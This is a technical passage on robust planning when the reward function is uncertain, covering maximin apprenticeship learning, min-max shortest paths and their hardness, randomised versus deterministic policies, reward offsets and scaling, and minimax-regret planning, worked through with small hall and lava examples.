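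Grand-Clément describes the same problem in terms of Pareto optimality. One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high under every candidate and higher under at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy is better under every candidate. Every maximin policy is weakly Pareto optimal and at least one is Pareto optimal, but others may not be Pareto optimal (his Theorem 4.4). In his example, which has two possible sets of transition probabilities, no policy can earn more than 1 under the first set. The maximin policies all earn 1 under the first set but anything from 1 to 2 under the second.

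Adding a fourth room, T, which gives (1, 0.5), creates a tie in the hall. Suppose the expert enters L twice and collects (2, 0). An apprentice that does the same has a smallest advantage of 0. An apprentice that enters T twice collects (2, 1), which includes an extra kilogram of the second material, but its smallest advantage is also 0. LPAL may therefore return either plan.

The iterative method always enters T in this example. Its update multiplies probabilities by positive numbers, so the second candidate's probability never drops to zero, and T is worth more than L under any mixture that includes that candidate. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if it is optimal for a mixture that gives every candidate positive probability. Each round of the iterative method produces such a policy if the planning is exact. This probably explains the method's better driving,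 but it doesn't guarantee a good final result, because another policy can dominate a mixture of Pareto-optimal policies.

The proof of Theorem 4.4 also provides a repair for LPAL. Among all the maximin policies, choose one with the highest sum of values over the candidates. If some other policy dominated it, that policy would have at least as high a minimum, so it would be a maximin policy as well, and its sum would be higher. This contradicts the choice. In practice, the planner solves the linear program once to find the optimal B, and then solves a second one that maximises

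Σ over k of Σ x(s, a)·wk·φ(s)

subject to the flow constraints and an advantage of at least B under each candidate. In the four-room hall, the second program chooses T twice.

Syed and colleagues didn't try the repaired method in their driving tests, but it would suit those tests well. A policy's average score over random weights is its score under the average weights. If the three weights have the same average, that score is proportional to the sum that the second program maximises. The repaired method should therefore do at least as well as the iterative one in those tests, apart from approximation errors. For other purposes, the planner can replace the plain sum with any weighted sum that gives every candidate a positive weight, and the argument still holds. The weights in that sum then determine which of the tied Pareto-optimal policies the apprentice follows.

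### Faster and online algorithms

Zahavy and colleagues found that Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is a version of the 1956 Frank-Wolfe method, which minimises a convex function over a convex set by repeatedly solving a linear problem and moving part of the way towards the solution. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert's feature counts, the set contains all achievable feature counts, and the linear problem is ordinary planning. This explains how the algorithm can approach the expert's feature counts without listing the deterministic policies, whose feature counts include all the corners of the set.

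Plain Frank-Wolfe reduces the share of an early, unhelpful policy only by adding other policies. An existing variant with "away steps" can take probability directly from a policy that no longer helps. The number of rounds needed to reach error ε then grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the multiplicative-weights bound grows with 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many rounds under the multiplicative-weights bound, but only a fixed number of extra rounds with away steps.

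That fixed number may be large, because it depends on the facial distance, a geometric property of the achievable set that Zahavy and colleagues cannot bound in terms of the decision process. With three features, γ = 0.9 and a facial distance of 1, their formula allows 2,400 rounds for the squared error to fall by a factor of about 2.7. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps converged clearly faster than the original method. But their method still matches the expert's feature counts, so faster convergence does not stop it from copying a bad expert.

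All these methods assume the apprentice can plan with known transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketched a way around this assumption, in which the apprentice estimates the transitions from the expert's trajectories and treats every rarely seen action as leading to a dead end. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021), the apprentice learns the transitions by acting. After each episode, it slightly improves its policy and slightly adjusts the cost function it currently treats as the worst case, so it never has to solve a full planning problem.

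They measure the apprentice's total shortfall against the expert over K episodes, under the single cost function that makes this total largest. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N expert trajectories, the shortfall is with high probability at most of the order of

√(H⁴·S²·A·K) + √(H³·S·A·K²/N).

Dividing by K gives the average per episode. The first term then shrinks as the apprentice gains experience, but the second depends only on the number of demonstrations. Halving the second term requires four times as many demonstrations.

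Exploring can help an apprentice even when it only has to follow an expert. With few demonstrations, it soon reaches states that it has never seen the expert handle, and it has to learn how to get back. In a small simulated problem, Shani and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without a bonus for trying uncertain actions, and the bonus consistently lowered the shortfall.

The analysis allows any cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action at each step. Because it assumes nothing about which outcomes are good, the best possible worst-case result is to equal the expert.

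### Adding a guess about the reward

Knowing the signs of the weights is one way to improve on a poor expert. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use a rough guess at the whole reward function. They work with costs, which the agent wants to keep low. Let ĉ be the guessed cost function, with one entry per state and action. Their method looks for a cost function c that minimises

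α·‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's expected cost under c − the lowest achievable cost under c).

The first term keeps c close to the guess, and the second favours cost functions under which the expert is nearly optimal. As α grows, the apprentice relies more on the guess and less on the expert. At α = 0, the guess has no effect and the problem reduces to an earlier apprenticeship-learning formulation.

By the minimax theorem, this is equivalent to a worst-case problem in which an opponent picks the cost function c to maximize how much the apprentice's expected cost exceeds the expert's, minus a penalty of α·‖c − ĉ‖² for moving away from the guess ĉ. The apprentice could keep this total at or below zero by copying the expert, so its optimal policy also keeps it at or below zero. Under the true costs, the apprentice's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most α times the squared distance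 between the true costs and the guess. The apprentice does at least as well as the expert if the guess is perfect, but it can do worse if the guess is bad. The earlier objectives rule out doing worse than the expert when the true weights are among the candidates and the estimates are exact.

Junca and Leiva tested the method on a shop with room for 15 units of stock and an average demand of 10. Ordering a unit actually cost 3, holding one cost 0.5, and the sale price was 15. The expert behaved as if these figures were 5, 8 and 15, and kept too little stock. The guess was 4, 2 and 14. With α = 0.1, the apprentice ordered the optimal amount except in the five states with the most stock, where it ordered one or two units. The learned cost function corresponded to about 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, so the policy was nearly optimal even though the holding cost was more than four times too high. Because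 the guess was much closer to the truth than the expert's figures were, it is hard to tell how much the demonstrations contributed.

In a grid world, their guess included only half the obstacles and half the goals. A moderate α brought the learned costs closer to the true ones. If α was too high, the learned costs could miss obstacles that the guess left out and the expert seldom went near. The right α depends on how good the guess and the expert are, and Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose it.

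## When a single trajectory must be good under every weight

Apprenticeship learning evaluates a policy by its average feature counts, whereas Equation 7 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper selects a single trajectory. The linear program they recommend for it in their appendix avoids the obstacle they mention there, because it doesn't need to split the worst-case total into rewards for separate states. But its solution may be a random choice among several trajectories.

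### What the program returns

When every move succeeds, following a fixed trajectory is one of the policies that the program considers. Its optimal value is therefore an upper bound on what any single trajectory can guarantee. In the hall, the bound is exact for two visits but not for one or three:

| Visits | Best single trajectory | Its worst-case reward | Value of the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
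| 1 | S | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | L, then R | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | L, R and S, in any order | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The gap of 0.1 understates the difference on an actual trip. With one visit, the program's solution is the earlier coin toss between L and R, which always sends the agent to a room that may be worthless. With three visits, every optimal solution avoids S, so the agent returns with three whole kilograms, at most one of them of the scarcer material. Any such trip is worth at most 1 in the worst case, compared with 1.4 for visiting each room once.

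The same thing can happen to Rob, the robot in *Inverse Reward Design*. Suppose he reaches two unfamiliar kinds of ground and knows that one of them is lava, but not which. Crossing the lava is worth −10, crossing the other ground is worth 0, and a detour around both is worth −6. Equation 7 selects the detour, because either crossing is worth −10 in the worst case. A coin toss between the crossings averages −5 whichever ground is lava, so the linear program selects that instead. If Rob follows that solution, he drives into lava half the time.

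The program is still a useful first step. If its solution is a single trajectory, that trajectory also solves Equation 7, because no other trajectory's worst case can exceed the program's optimal value. If the solution is a mixture, the planner can compute the worst case of each trajectory in it and keep the trajectory whose worst case is best. In the one-visit hall, this shows only that the optimal value of Equation 7 lies between 0 and 0.5.

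### Where the coin comes from

With a known reward, the program has a deterministic solution at a corner of its feasible region. For one visit to the hall, this region is a triangle with corners L, R and S. With two candidates, the program maximises the smaller of x_L + 0.4·x_S and x_R + 0.4·x_S. These are equal on the line x_L = x_R, which runs from S to the midpoint of the side between L and R. The maximum is at that midpoint, where the agent enters L or R with equal probability. The weight constraints make this point a new corner of the feasible region, so a solver that only visits corners still finds it.

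Methods that plan for one mixture of candidates at a time, such as the iterative algorithm for apprenticeship learning, also cannot select room S, because S is worth 0.4 under every mixture and the better of L and R is always worth at least 0.5. Grand-Clément proves that, when the transition probabilities are known, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some mixture. The theorem doesn't apply to S, which isn't Pareto-optimal because the coin toss is worth more under both candidates. S is the best choice only if the agent isn't allowed to randomise.

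*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows that the relative loss from ruling out randomisation can be arbitrarily large, using an example much like the one-visit hall without room S.

### The min-max shortest path problem

If every move succeeds, Equation 7 is a version of the min-max shortest path problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1990s. States become points in a network, moves become arcs, and each candidate weight vector gives every arc a cost. The problem is to find the path whose highest cost over all the candidates is as low as possible. Reversing the signs of the rewards turns them into costs. If all paths have the same number of arcs, adding a large enough constant to every cost then makes the costs non-negative without changing which path is best.

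Standard algorithms find the shortest path quickly when there is one known cost vector. The problem becomes NP-hard when the path must be good under two possible cost vectors, a 1997 result that *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) credits to Kouvelis and Yu. In *On the robust shortest path problem* (1998), Yu and Yang prove that it remains hard with two vectors even in layered networks of width two, where the path passes through a series of stages with at most two points each.

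A variant of the hall explains why. Suppose the agent makes five visits, with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 kg on offer, and at each visit takes the full amount in either the first material or the second. The worst case is best when the two totals are equal, which is possible here because 5 + 8 = 3 + 4 + 6 = 13. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split evenly is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The linear program avoids this problem because it only needs the totals to be equal on average. A fair coin toss at every visit gives an average of 13 kg of each material, and the program's value is half the total whether or not an even split exists.

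The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are large. Accordingly, Yu and Yang give an algorithm that is fast for any fixed number of candidates when the costs are small whole numbers. If the number of candidates is unlimited, the planning problem is hard even with small costs.

An approximate answer may be good enough, and for costs a simple method is to take the shortest path under the average of the K cost vectors. This path's highest cost is at most the sum of its K costs, which is K times its average cost. Its average cost is no higher than the best path's average, which is at most the best path's highest cost. The method's highest cost is therefore at most K times the best path's. *On the approximability of minmax (regret) network optimization problems* (Kasperski and Zieliński, 2008) shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for every K, unless every problem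 in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

Their proof encodes a logic formula as a network. Each clause becomes a fork with three arcs, one for each literal that would make the clause true. For every pair of arcs with contradictory literals, such as "x" and "not x", there is a cost vector under which those two arcs cost 1 and all others cost 0. If some assignment satisfies the formula, some path avoids contradictions and costs at most 1 under every vector. Otherwise, every path costs at least 2 under some vector. Replacing each arc with a copy of the whole network raises this lower bound from 2 to 4, and repeating the step raises it further.

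*Approximating some network problems with scenarios* (Kasperski and Zieliński, 2018) does better by rounding the linear program's fractional solution to a path, which guarantees a factor of order √(n·log K / log log K) in a network with n points. Rounding alone can't improve much on this, because in some networks the best path costs about √n times the program's bound. *Randomized Rounding over Dynamic Programs* (2025) uses a different method to reach a factor of order n^ε·log K for any fixed ε above 0. If K is fixed, an algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum, but the running time given in *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (2016) for such an algorithm includes the size of the network raised to the power K.

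These factors don't carry over to rewards. In the one-visit hall, planning for the average weights can lead to L, whose worst case is 0, although S guarantees 0.4. If P ≠ NP and the number of candidates is unlimited, no fast algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the best worst-case reward. In the proof, the agent chooses "true" or "false" for one variable of a formula at each visit. For each clause, one feature counts the choices that make the clause true, and one candidate rewards only that feature. The best worst-case reward is at least 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and 0 if none does. A fast algorithm that always obtained 1% of the optimum could therefore decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

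### Candidate sets that keep the problem easy

If arc costs vary independently within intervals, the planner can set them all to their upper limits. Bertsimas and Sim made this less pessimistic by adding a budget, so that at most Γ arcs can exceed their normal costs. In a small network from *Robust and Distributionally Robust Shortest Path problems* (Filippi, Maggioni and Speranza, 2025), one route costs 12 in the worst case and another costs 13. If at most two arcs can be at their upper limits, the second route costs at most 11 and becomes the better choice.

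The budgeted problem is still easy to solve. Let d_a be the largest possible increase on arc a. The worst-case increase for a path is the sum of its Γ largest d_a, which equals

min over θ ≥ 0 of [ Γ·θ + Σ max(d_a − θ, 0) ], summing over the arcs a on the path.

For a fixed θ, this is a constant plus a separate cost for each arc, so minimising it together with the normal costs is an ordinary shortest path problem. The planner only has to try θ = 0 and the values d_a, so it solves at most one more problem than there are arcs, even though the number of cost vectors can be very large.

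This shortcut fails when chance affects the moves. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is then NP-hard, even if the task has two steps and only one final reward can fall. In their proof, chance sends the agent to one of 3n states with different probabilities, and the policy sends each of these to one of n final states. Each final state is worth 1, but one of them may be worth nothing. The policy loses least if it spreads the probability evenly over the final states, and deciding whether it can do so is again a partition problem. A randomising agent can always spread it evenly by choosing a final state uniformly at random. For this two-step case, they give a fast algorithm that obtains almost a fifth of the best deterministic value. For longer tasks and larger budgets, they show that no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of that value unless P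 = NP.

### Adding the totals to the state

One exact method adds the time step and the running feature counts c to the state. The agent receives no reward until the end of the trajectory, when it receives min over k of wk·c.

The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a known reward, so the agent can again plan backwards and safely re-plan on the way, and some deterministic policy is optimal. If every move succeeds, the solution is the trajectory that satisfies Equation 7. In a random environment, the expected final reward is the average of each trajectory's worst case, so the same method exactly maximises B, the per-trajectory minimum. It doesn't maximise C, because C isn't the expectation of any final reward.

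Suppose the agent in the hall has two visits, but 10% of its attempts to enter L end in R and vice versa. Attempts to enter S always succeed. After a first visit to L, aiming for R is worth 0.9 and entering S is worth 0.4. After R, the agent should aim for L, which is also worth 0.9. After S, the best choice is S again, worth 0.8. The agent should first aim for L or R, then aim for whichever of the two it hasn't entered, which gives a B of 0.9. A fixed plan of aiming for L and then R is worth only 0.82, because it succeeds only if both moves work or both go wrong. The linear program's value is 1, which is higher than any policy's B in this version.

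The drawback is the number of enlarged states. If a robot crosses one cell at each step, there are up to 1,326 possible count vectors after 50 steps with three types of terrain, and up to 12.6 billion with ten. The planner may need all of them for every cell of the map.

When there are fewer candidates than features, it is cheaper to keep the candidates' running totals, and only the differences between them matter. For two candidates with totals c1 and c2,

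min(c1, c2) = c2 + min(c1 − c2, 0).

The planner can add up the reward under w2 at each step and add the second term at the end, so the state needs only the difference c1 − c2. In the hall, L raises the difference by 1, R lowers it by 1 and S leaves it unchanged. After 100 visits the difference has 201 possible values, whereas there are 5,151 combinations of visit counts for the three rooms. With K candidates the planner needs K − 1 differences, so a list of 50 is impractical without further tricks, even if each difference takes only ten values. With discounting, the totals also depend on the order of the visits, so the planner usually has to round them and accept a small error.

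When every move succeeds, the planner can discard many enlarged states. Filippi and colleagues describe a method that Murthy and Her published in 1992, which labels each point in the network with the costs of a path to it under every candidate. A label is unnecessary if another path to the same point is at least as good under every candidate. In the three-visit hall, for example, the planner can drop two visits to S, which give (0.8, 0.8), because visiting L and R gives (1, 1). It can also drop two visits to L, because a third visit adds at most a kilogram of the second material. The worst case is then at most 1, and L, R and S together are already known to reach 1.4. Murthy and Her's more elaborate bounds made hard instances on grid networks several orders of magnitude faster to solve. In a random environment, the planner can't simply drop dominated states, because chance may put the agent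 in one.

### Integer programs

The other exact approach keeps the linear program and requires every variable to be 0 or 1. If the model has a separate copy of each state for each time step and every move succeeds, each solution is a single trajectory. Kasperski and Zieliński write the min-max shortest path problem in this form.

Solvers for integer programs first ignore the requirement that variables be whole numbers, then enforce it on one variable at a time. In the one-visit hall, the linear program returns x_L = x_R = ½ and a bound of 0.5. The solver then splits the problem into a branch with x_L = 1, where the worst case is 0, and a branch with x_L = 0, where the best solution is S, worth 0.4. All variables are whole numbers in both solutions, so S is optimal. On larger problems, the solver can skip any branch whose bound is below the best trajectory found so far. The method therefore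 works well when the linear program's bound is close to the true answer, but it can take exponential time.

In a random environment, the variables x(s, a) are expected numbers of visits, so they can't all be 0 or 1. The planner can instead add a yes-or-no variable z(s, a) for each action, with the constraints

x(s, a) ≤ z(s, a) / (1 − γ) and Σ z(s, a) = 1 for each state, summing over actions.

These force the agent to pick one action per state. The solution is the best deterministic stationary policy under C, which still averages over random trajectories. So a designer who wants each run to be good has to use the enlarged state.

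### Whether to toss the coin

According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, multi-objective reinforcement learning more often uses the utility of expected returns, the equivalent of C, while game theory more often uses the expected utility of returns, the equivalent of B. A designer who adopts an existing multi-objective method will therefore often get C without choosing it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows how misleading C can be with an example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has zero utility in every episode.

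An agent that repeats a task many times doesn't need the coin, although the usual advice for that case, to maximise C, seems to favour it. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) also gives this advice. Over 100 one-visit trips, an agent that alternates between L and R brings back the right material on exactly 50. An agent that tosses a coin each time brings it back on 40 to 60 of them in roughly 95% of cases. A coin is still useful if the agent can't keep count, or if many robots make one trip each without coordinating. It is also useful against a real opponent who picks the weights before each trip and could learn a fixed schedule.

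For a single trip, the case for the coin depends on how the owner measures reward. The coin is worth 0.5 on average whichever material the owner needs, and S is worth 0.4. If an even chance of 1 is as good to the owner as a certain 0.5, the coin is better under both candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this attitude to chance in their model of Alice, who judges a proxy by the average true reward of the robot's random trajectories.

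An owner may still reject the coin because the numbers understate an irreversible loss. In the lava example, the coin beats the detour only because crossing lava is worth −10. If losing Rob should count as −15, the coin averages −7.5 and the linear program also chooses the detour. So a designer who dislikes the program's solution should check the weights first.

Other objections don't concern the weights. Puhl, writing about robust paths, argues that the expected value "loses its relevance" when a problem is solved only once. Wu and colleagues list practical reasons to avoid randomised policies. Doctors who randomise between treatments may face liability claims, pedestrians can't predict a car that behaves differently in identical situations, and engineers find it hard to debug a machine whose behaviour they can't reproduce. In some problems, an action is a choice of factory layout, which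 can't be changed at every visit to a state.

A designer can also allow the coin but limit how badly a run can turn out. Using the enlarged state, the planner forbids every trajectory whose worst-case total falls below a chosen floor, then solves the linear program over the rest. If the environment is random, there may be no policy that always meets the floor. With three visits to the hall and a floor of 1, the agent can enter L and R once each, then toss a coin between them for the last visit. It averages 1.5 under either candidate and never gets less than 1. With a floor of 1.4, it has to enter each room once. With only one visit, any floor above 0 rules out the coin and leaves only S.

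## What the reward is measured against: offsets, scale and regret

If an agent knows its reward function, its designer can add the same constant to the reward of every trajectory, or multiply all rewards by 10, without changing the best policy. With several candidate weight vectors, such a change may affect one candidate more than another. The maximin policy can then change even though the ranking of policies under each candidate stays the same. The designer therefore has to decide what a reward of zero means and how large a unit of reward is under each candidate.

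### Moving the zero

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions with features (5, 2) and (1, 3), and the candidate weights are w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). The first action earns 5 under w1 and 2 under w2, while the second earns 1 under w1 and 3 under w2. Their worst cases are 2 and 1, so the agent takes the first.

Now suppose a programmer re-encodes the features by subtracting (1, 3) from both actions, so that the second action's features are all zero. The first action's features become (4, −1), with a worst case of −1. The second action's worst case is 0, so the agent takes the second action.

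The shift lowers the value of both actions by 1 under w1 and by 3 under w2, so the difference between them stays the same under each candidate. But the first action's worst case is under w2, so its worst-case value falls by 3, while the second's is under w1 and falls by only 1. An agent that maximised the average over the candidates would make the same choice as before, because the average falls by the same amount for both actions.

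A planner can make the zero explicit by choosing a reference point and subtracting its reward ck under each candidate:

max over ξ of min over k of [ wk·φ(ξ) − ck ].

Only the differences between the ck matter. In the example, the agent picks the second action whenever c2 exceeds c1 by more than 1. If the reference point is one of the agent's options, that option is worth exactly 0, and the agent gives it up only for an option that is better under every candidate. Any option can therefore be made the default by using it as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the result undesirable because the zero of a feature encoding is typically arbitrary.

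The evidence about the weights can't determine which offset to use either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant vector φ₀ to the training features leaves the posterior unchanged, because the shift multiplies both the numerator and every term of Z(w) by exp(β·w·φ₀), which cancels. Two programmers whose encodings differ by a constant vector would therefore infer the same weights from the same proxy, but could still send the robot along different routes.

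### Three reference points

The appendix of *Inverse Reward Design* compares three ways to choose ck. All three remove the dependence on the encoding, because a shift changes the trajectory's reward and the reference by the same amount. They lead the agent to act differently when the candidates disagree.

The simplest is the initial state. The planner subtracts the features of the starting state s₀ from those of every state, so that for a trajectory of T steps

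ck = T · wk·φ(s₀).

Staying put is then worth 0 under every candidate, so a very uncertain agent stays where it is, or tries to. The hall example already uses this reference point, since the hall itself contains no material. This reference point works poorly when standing still is unsafe or impossible. For example, a car that is unsure of its passengers' preferences would put them in danger by stopping on a motorway.

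The second reference point is the training behaviour,

ck = wk·φ̃,

where φ̃ again stands for the feature counts that the proxy produces in the training environment. The agent then tries to match what it would have encountered in training. This resembles using an expert's reward as the reference, but an apprentice can always copy the expert, whereas the training trajectory may have no counterpart in the new environment. If the target is twice as far away as it was in training, every route may fall short of the reference under some candidate. The agent then picks the route with the smallest shortfall, which may have little to do with what the designer wanted.

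The third compares a trajectory with all the others:

ck = log ∫ exp( wk·φ(ξ) ) dξ.

With this choice, wk·φ(ξ) − ck is the logarithm of the probability that a noisy planner with weights wk would take ξ. The agent therefore picks a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate. In the two-action example, c1 is about 5.02 and c2 is about 3.31. The worst case is then −1.31 for the first action and −4.02 for the second, so the agent takes the first action, whatever the encoding.

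One drawback is that the integral runs over every possible trajectory, and another is that it counts near-duplicates separately. If the second action came in 32 versions with identical features, c2 would rise to about 6.48 and c1 only to 5.46, and the agent would switch to the second action even though it had gained no new kind of option.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the three reference points on the two Lavaland problems with known terrain features, one with lava and one with two sensors. The differences were substantial, though smaller than those between per-state and trajectory-wide minima. The training feature counts did best, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. Lava covers little of each test map, so Rob can usually find a route much like the ones he took in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, and the result is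 little evidence of what would work in an environment where the old routes have disappeared.

### Changing the scale

Multiply the first candidate in the hall by 10, so that w1 = (10, 0) and w2 stays at (0, 1). An agent that knew w1 to be true would behave exactly as before, because all its rewards have grown in proportion. The constraints of the linear program become

B ≤ 10·x_L + 4·x_S and B ≤ x_R + 0.4·x_S.

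Adding 1/11 of the first to 10/11 of the second gives B ≤ (10/11)·(x_L + x_R) + (8/11)·x_S, which is at most 20/11 for two visits. The agent reaches this bound by visiting L 2/11 times and R 20/11 times on average. Before the change, it visited each room once on average.

A visit to L now earns so much reward under w1 that a few are enough, and the agent spends the rest of its time guarding against w2. An owner who needs the first material gets an average of 0.18 kg per trip instead of 1 kg. This may be what the designer intended. If a kilogram of the first material is worth $10 to an owner who needs it, and a kilogram of the second $1, the policy guarantees an average of about $1.82 per trip whichever material the owner needs. But if the factor of 10 doesn't reflect a difference in value, the agent neglects the first material because of an arbitrary choice of units.

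Inferred weights are particularly likely to have an arbitrary scale. In the model of how Alice writes her proxy, the weights w appear only in the product β·w, where β is her skill, so doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling her skill. Only the prior separates the two. A long weight vector in the posterior may therefore mean that Alice is more skilled, not that she has more at stake.

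Normalising the weight vectors, the obvious remedy, makes the result depend on the units of the features instead. Syed and Schapire's weights, for instance, add up to 1, and Abbeel and Ng's weight vectors have length at most 1. If a programmer records the first material in units of 100 grams, a visit to L has the features (10, 0). With the normalised weights (1, 0), the visit earns 10, as in the rescaled hall.

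A planner can avoid both problems by normalising the values of policies. It computes the highest and lowest achievable value under each candidate and scores a policy by

( value − lowest ) / ( highest − lowest ).

This requires solving two ordinary planning problems per candidate and removes the effects of both offset and scale. In the rescaled hall, it restores equal visits to L and R.

However, the score does depend on what else the agent could do. If we add a room to the original hall where the agent loses 9 kg of the first material and gains nothing, values under w1 range from −18 to 2, while values under w2 still range from 0 to 2. A kilogram of the first material then changes the score by 1/20, and a kilogram of the second changes it by 1/2. The added room makes the best policy again visit L 2/11 times and R 20/11 times, even though the agent never enters that room.

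### Minimax regret

Another natural reference point is the best the agent could have done. The regret of a policy π under weights w is

regret(π, w) = V*(w) − w·μ(π),

where V*(w) is the highest value that any policy achieves under w. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over the candidates as small as possible. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which they first presented in 2009, trace the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

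Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, gives a small example in which maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. One action yields a reward between 0 and 3, and the other between 1 and 2. Maximin chooses the second action, which guarantees 1. But if the first action would have yielded 3 and the second yields 1, the agent's regret is 2. Choosing by a fair coin toss limits the regret to 1. In the worst cases, the rewards are either 3 and 1, where the agent averages 2 instead of 3, or 0 and 2, where it averages 1 instead of 2.

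For a finite list of candidates, the planner first solves an ordinary planning problem for each one to find V*(wk). It then solves the linear program

minimise D subject to

- D ≥ V*(wk) − Σ x(s, a)·wk·φ(s), for each candidate k,
- the flow constraint for each state,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action.

This is the apprenticeship learning program with the expert's value replaced by the best achievable value. A stationary policy is again enough, by the same argument about occupancy measures.

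In the original hall, the best achievable value is 2 under either candidate. Subtracting the same number from both changes nothing, so the maximin and minimax-regret policies coincide. In the rescaled hall, the best values are 20 and 2. Without visits to S, the regrets are 20 − 10·x_L and 2 − x_R, and they are equal when the agent visits L 20/11 times and R 2/11 times. This is the reverse of the maximin mixture:

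| Expected visits | Reward under w1 | Reward under w2 | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L 2/11, R 20/11 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| L 1, R 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| L 20/11, R 2/11 | 18.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Maximin favours the candidate under which rewards are low, while minimax regret favours the one under which a mistake loses the most reward. The same holds if the agent must commit to one trip and can't choose by coin flip. The maximin trip is then R and S, with a worst case of 1.4, while the trip with the lowest regret is L twice.

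So regret doesn't depend on offsets, but it still depends on scale. If the planner also divides each regret by the gap between the highest and lowest achievable values, the result is 1 minus the normalised score from before. Maximin on the normalised score and minimax on the normalised regret are then the same criterion.

### When inequalities define the set of weights

For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the weights. To see this, write it as

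regret(π, w) = max over π′ of w·( μ(π′) − μ(π) ).

Each π′ contributes a linear function of w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so the worst weights can always be found at a corner of the allowed set. It also follows that adding mixtures of the candidates to a finite list never raises the worst regret, so the program above covers them without change.

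If inequalities define the set of weights, it may have too many corners to list. Duality made the list unnecessary for the worst-case reward, but it doesn't help with regret, because the opponent chooses both the weights w and the comparison policy π′, and the objective multiplies the two.

Xu proves that even checking a given policy is hard. If linear inequalities define the set of reward functions, deciding whether the policy's worst regret is at least 1 is NP-complete. Xu and Shie Mannor published the result as a paper in the same year. In the proof, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of −1, and an alternative that leads at random to one of n states. Each state has two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 and add up to −1. The safe action has a regret of 1 only if one of the two actions in every state has a reward of 0, which makes each state a yes-or-no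 choice. The remaining inequalities on the rewards can then encode any instance of the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of linear constraints.

If the reward for each state-action pair lies in its own independent interval, a maximin planner needs only the lower limits. A minimax-regret planner needs both limits, because the opponent lowers the rewards that the agent collects more of than π′ does and raises those it collects less of. No single reward function is therefore worst for every policy. Planning backwards with a separate worst case at each step doesn't solve the regret problem because, as Regan and Boutilier note, it would let the opponent choose the rewards independently at each stage.

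### Finding the worst weights one at a time

Regan and Boutilier solve the problem with constraint generation, which starts from a short list of reward functions and extends it only where necessary:

1. Solve the linear program for the reward functions on the list. Its value is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the list may leave out the worst case.
2. Find the allowed reward function under which the resulting policy has the most regret. This gives an upper bound.
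3. If the bounds agree, stop. Otherwise add the new reward function to the list and repeat.

In the rescaled hall, when the list contains only w1, the plan is L twice and the lower bound is 0. The second step then finds w2, which gives this plan a regret of 2. With both w1 and w2 on the list, the program returns the mixture of 20/11 and 2/11, and both bounds equal 20/11.

The second step is the hard one. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, with one yes-or-no variable for each state and action to describe the opponent's policy. On random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank quickly at first. Computing time grew faster than the number of states, but dropping the whole-number requirement made the computation much faster and kept the average error in the minimax regret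 well under 10%.

They computed the regret mainly to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and the answer halves one interval. Their method asks about wide intervals that matter to the current policy or to the opponent's. In the random problems, which had 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total length of the intervals, remained at that point. Always halving the longest interval reduced that total to about 16% but lowered the regret more slowly.

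In a second test, the agent divided three units of computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and the regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations. The same questioning strategy with maximin policies asked about 68% of them. The regret-based policies also lost much less reward under the true reward function. However, these tests probably show maximin at its weakest, because they used independent intervals, where a maximin planner ignores everything the user says about upper limits.

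*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) makes the second step easier. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one allowed reward function. The opponent's comparison policy is always nondominated, so the planner can compute the nondominated policies in advance and then solve one small linear program for each. On problems with three to seven states, this method was roughly ten times as fast as the mixed-integer program.

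The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no properties of the state (four parameters), the average number of nondominated policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. With 64 states, the average rose from about 2 for two parameters to about 10 for four, 760 for six and more than 6,100 for eight, and the time to find them rose from one second to 22 hours. The method is therefore far better suited to rewards that depend on a few features than to rewards with a separate unknown value for each state.

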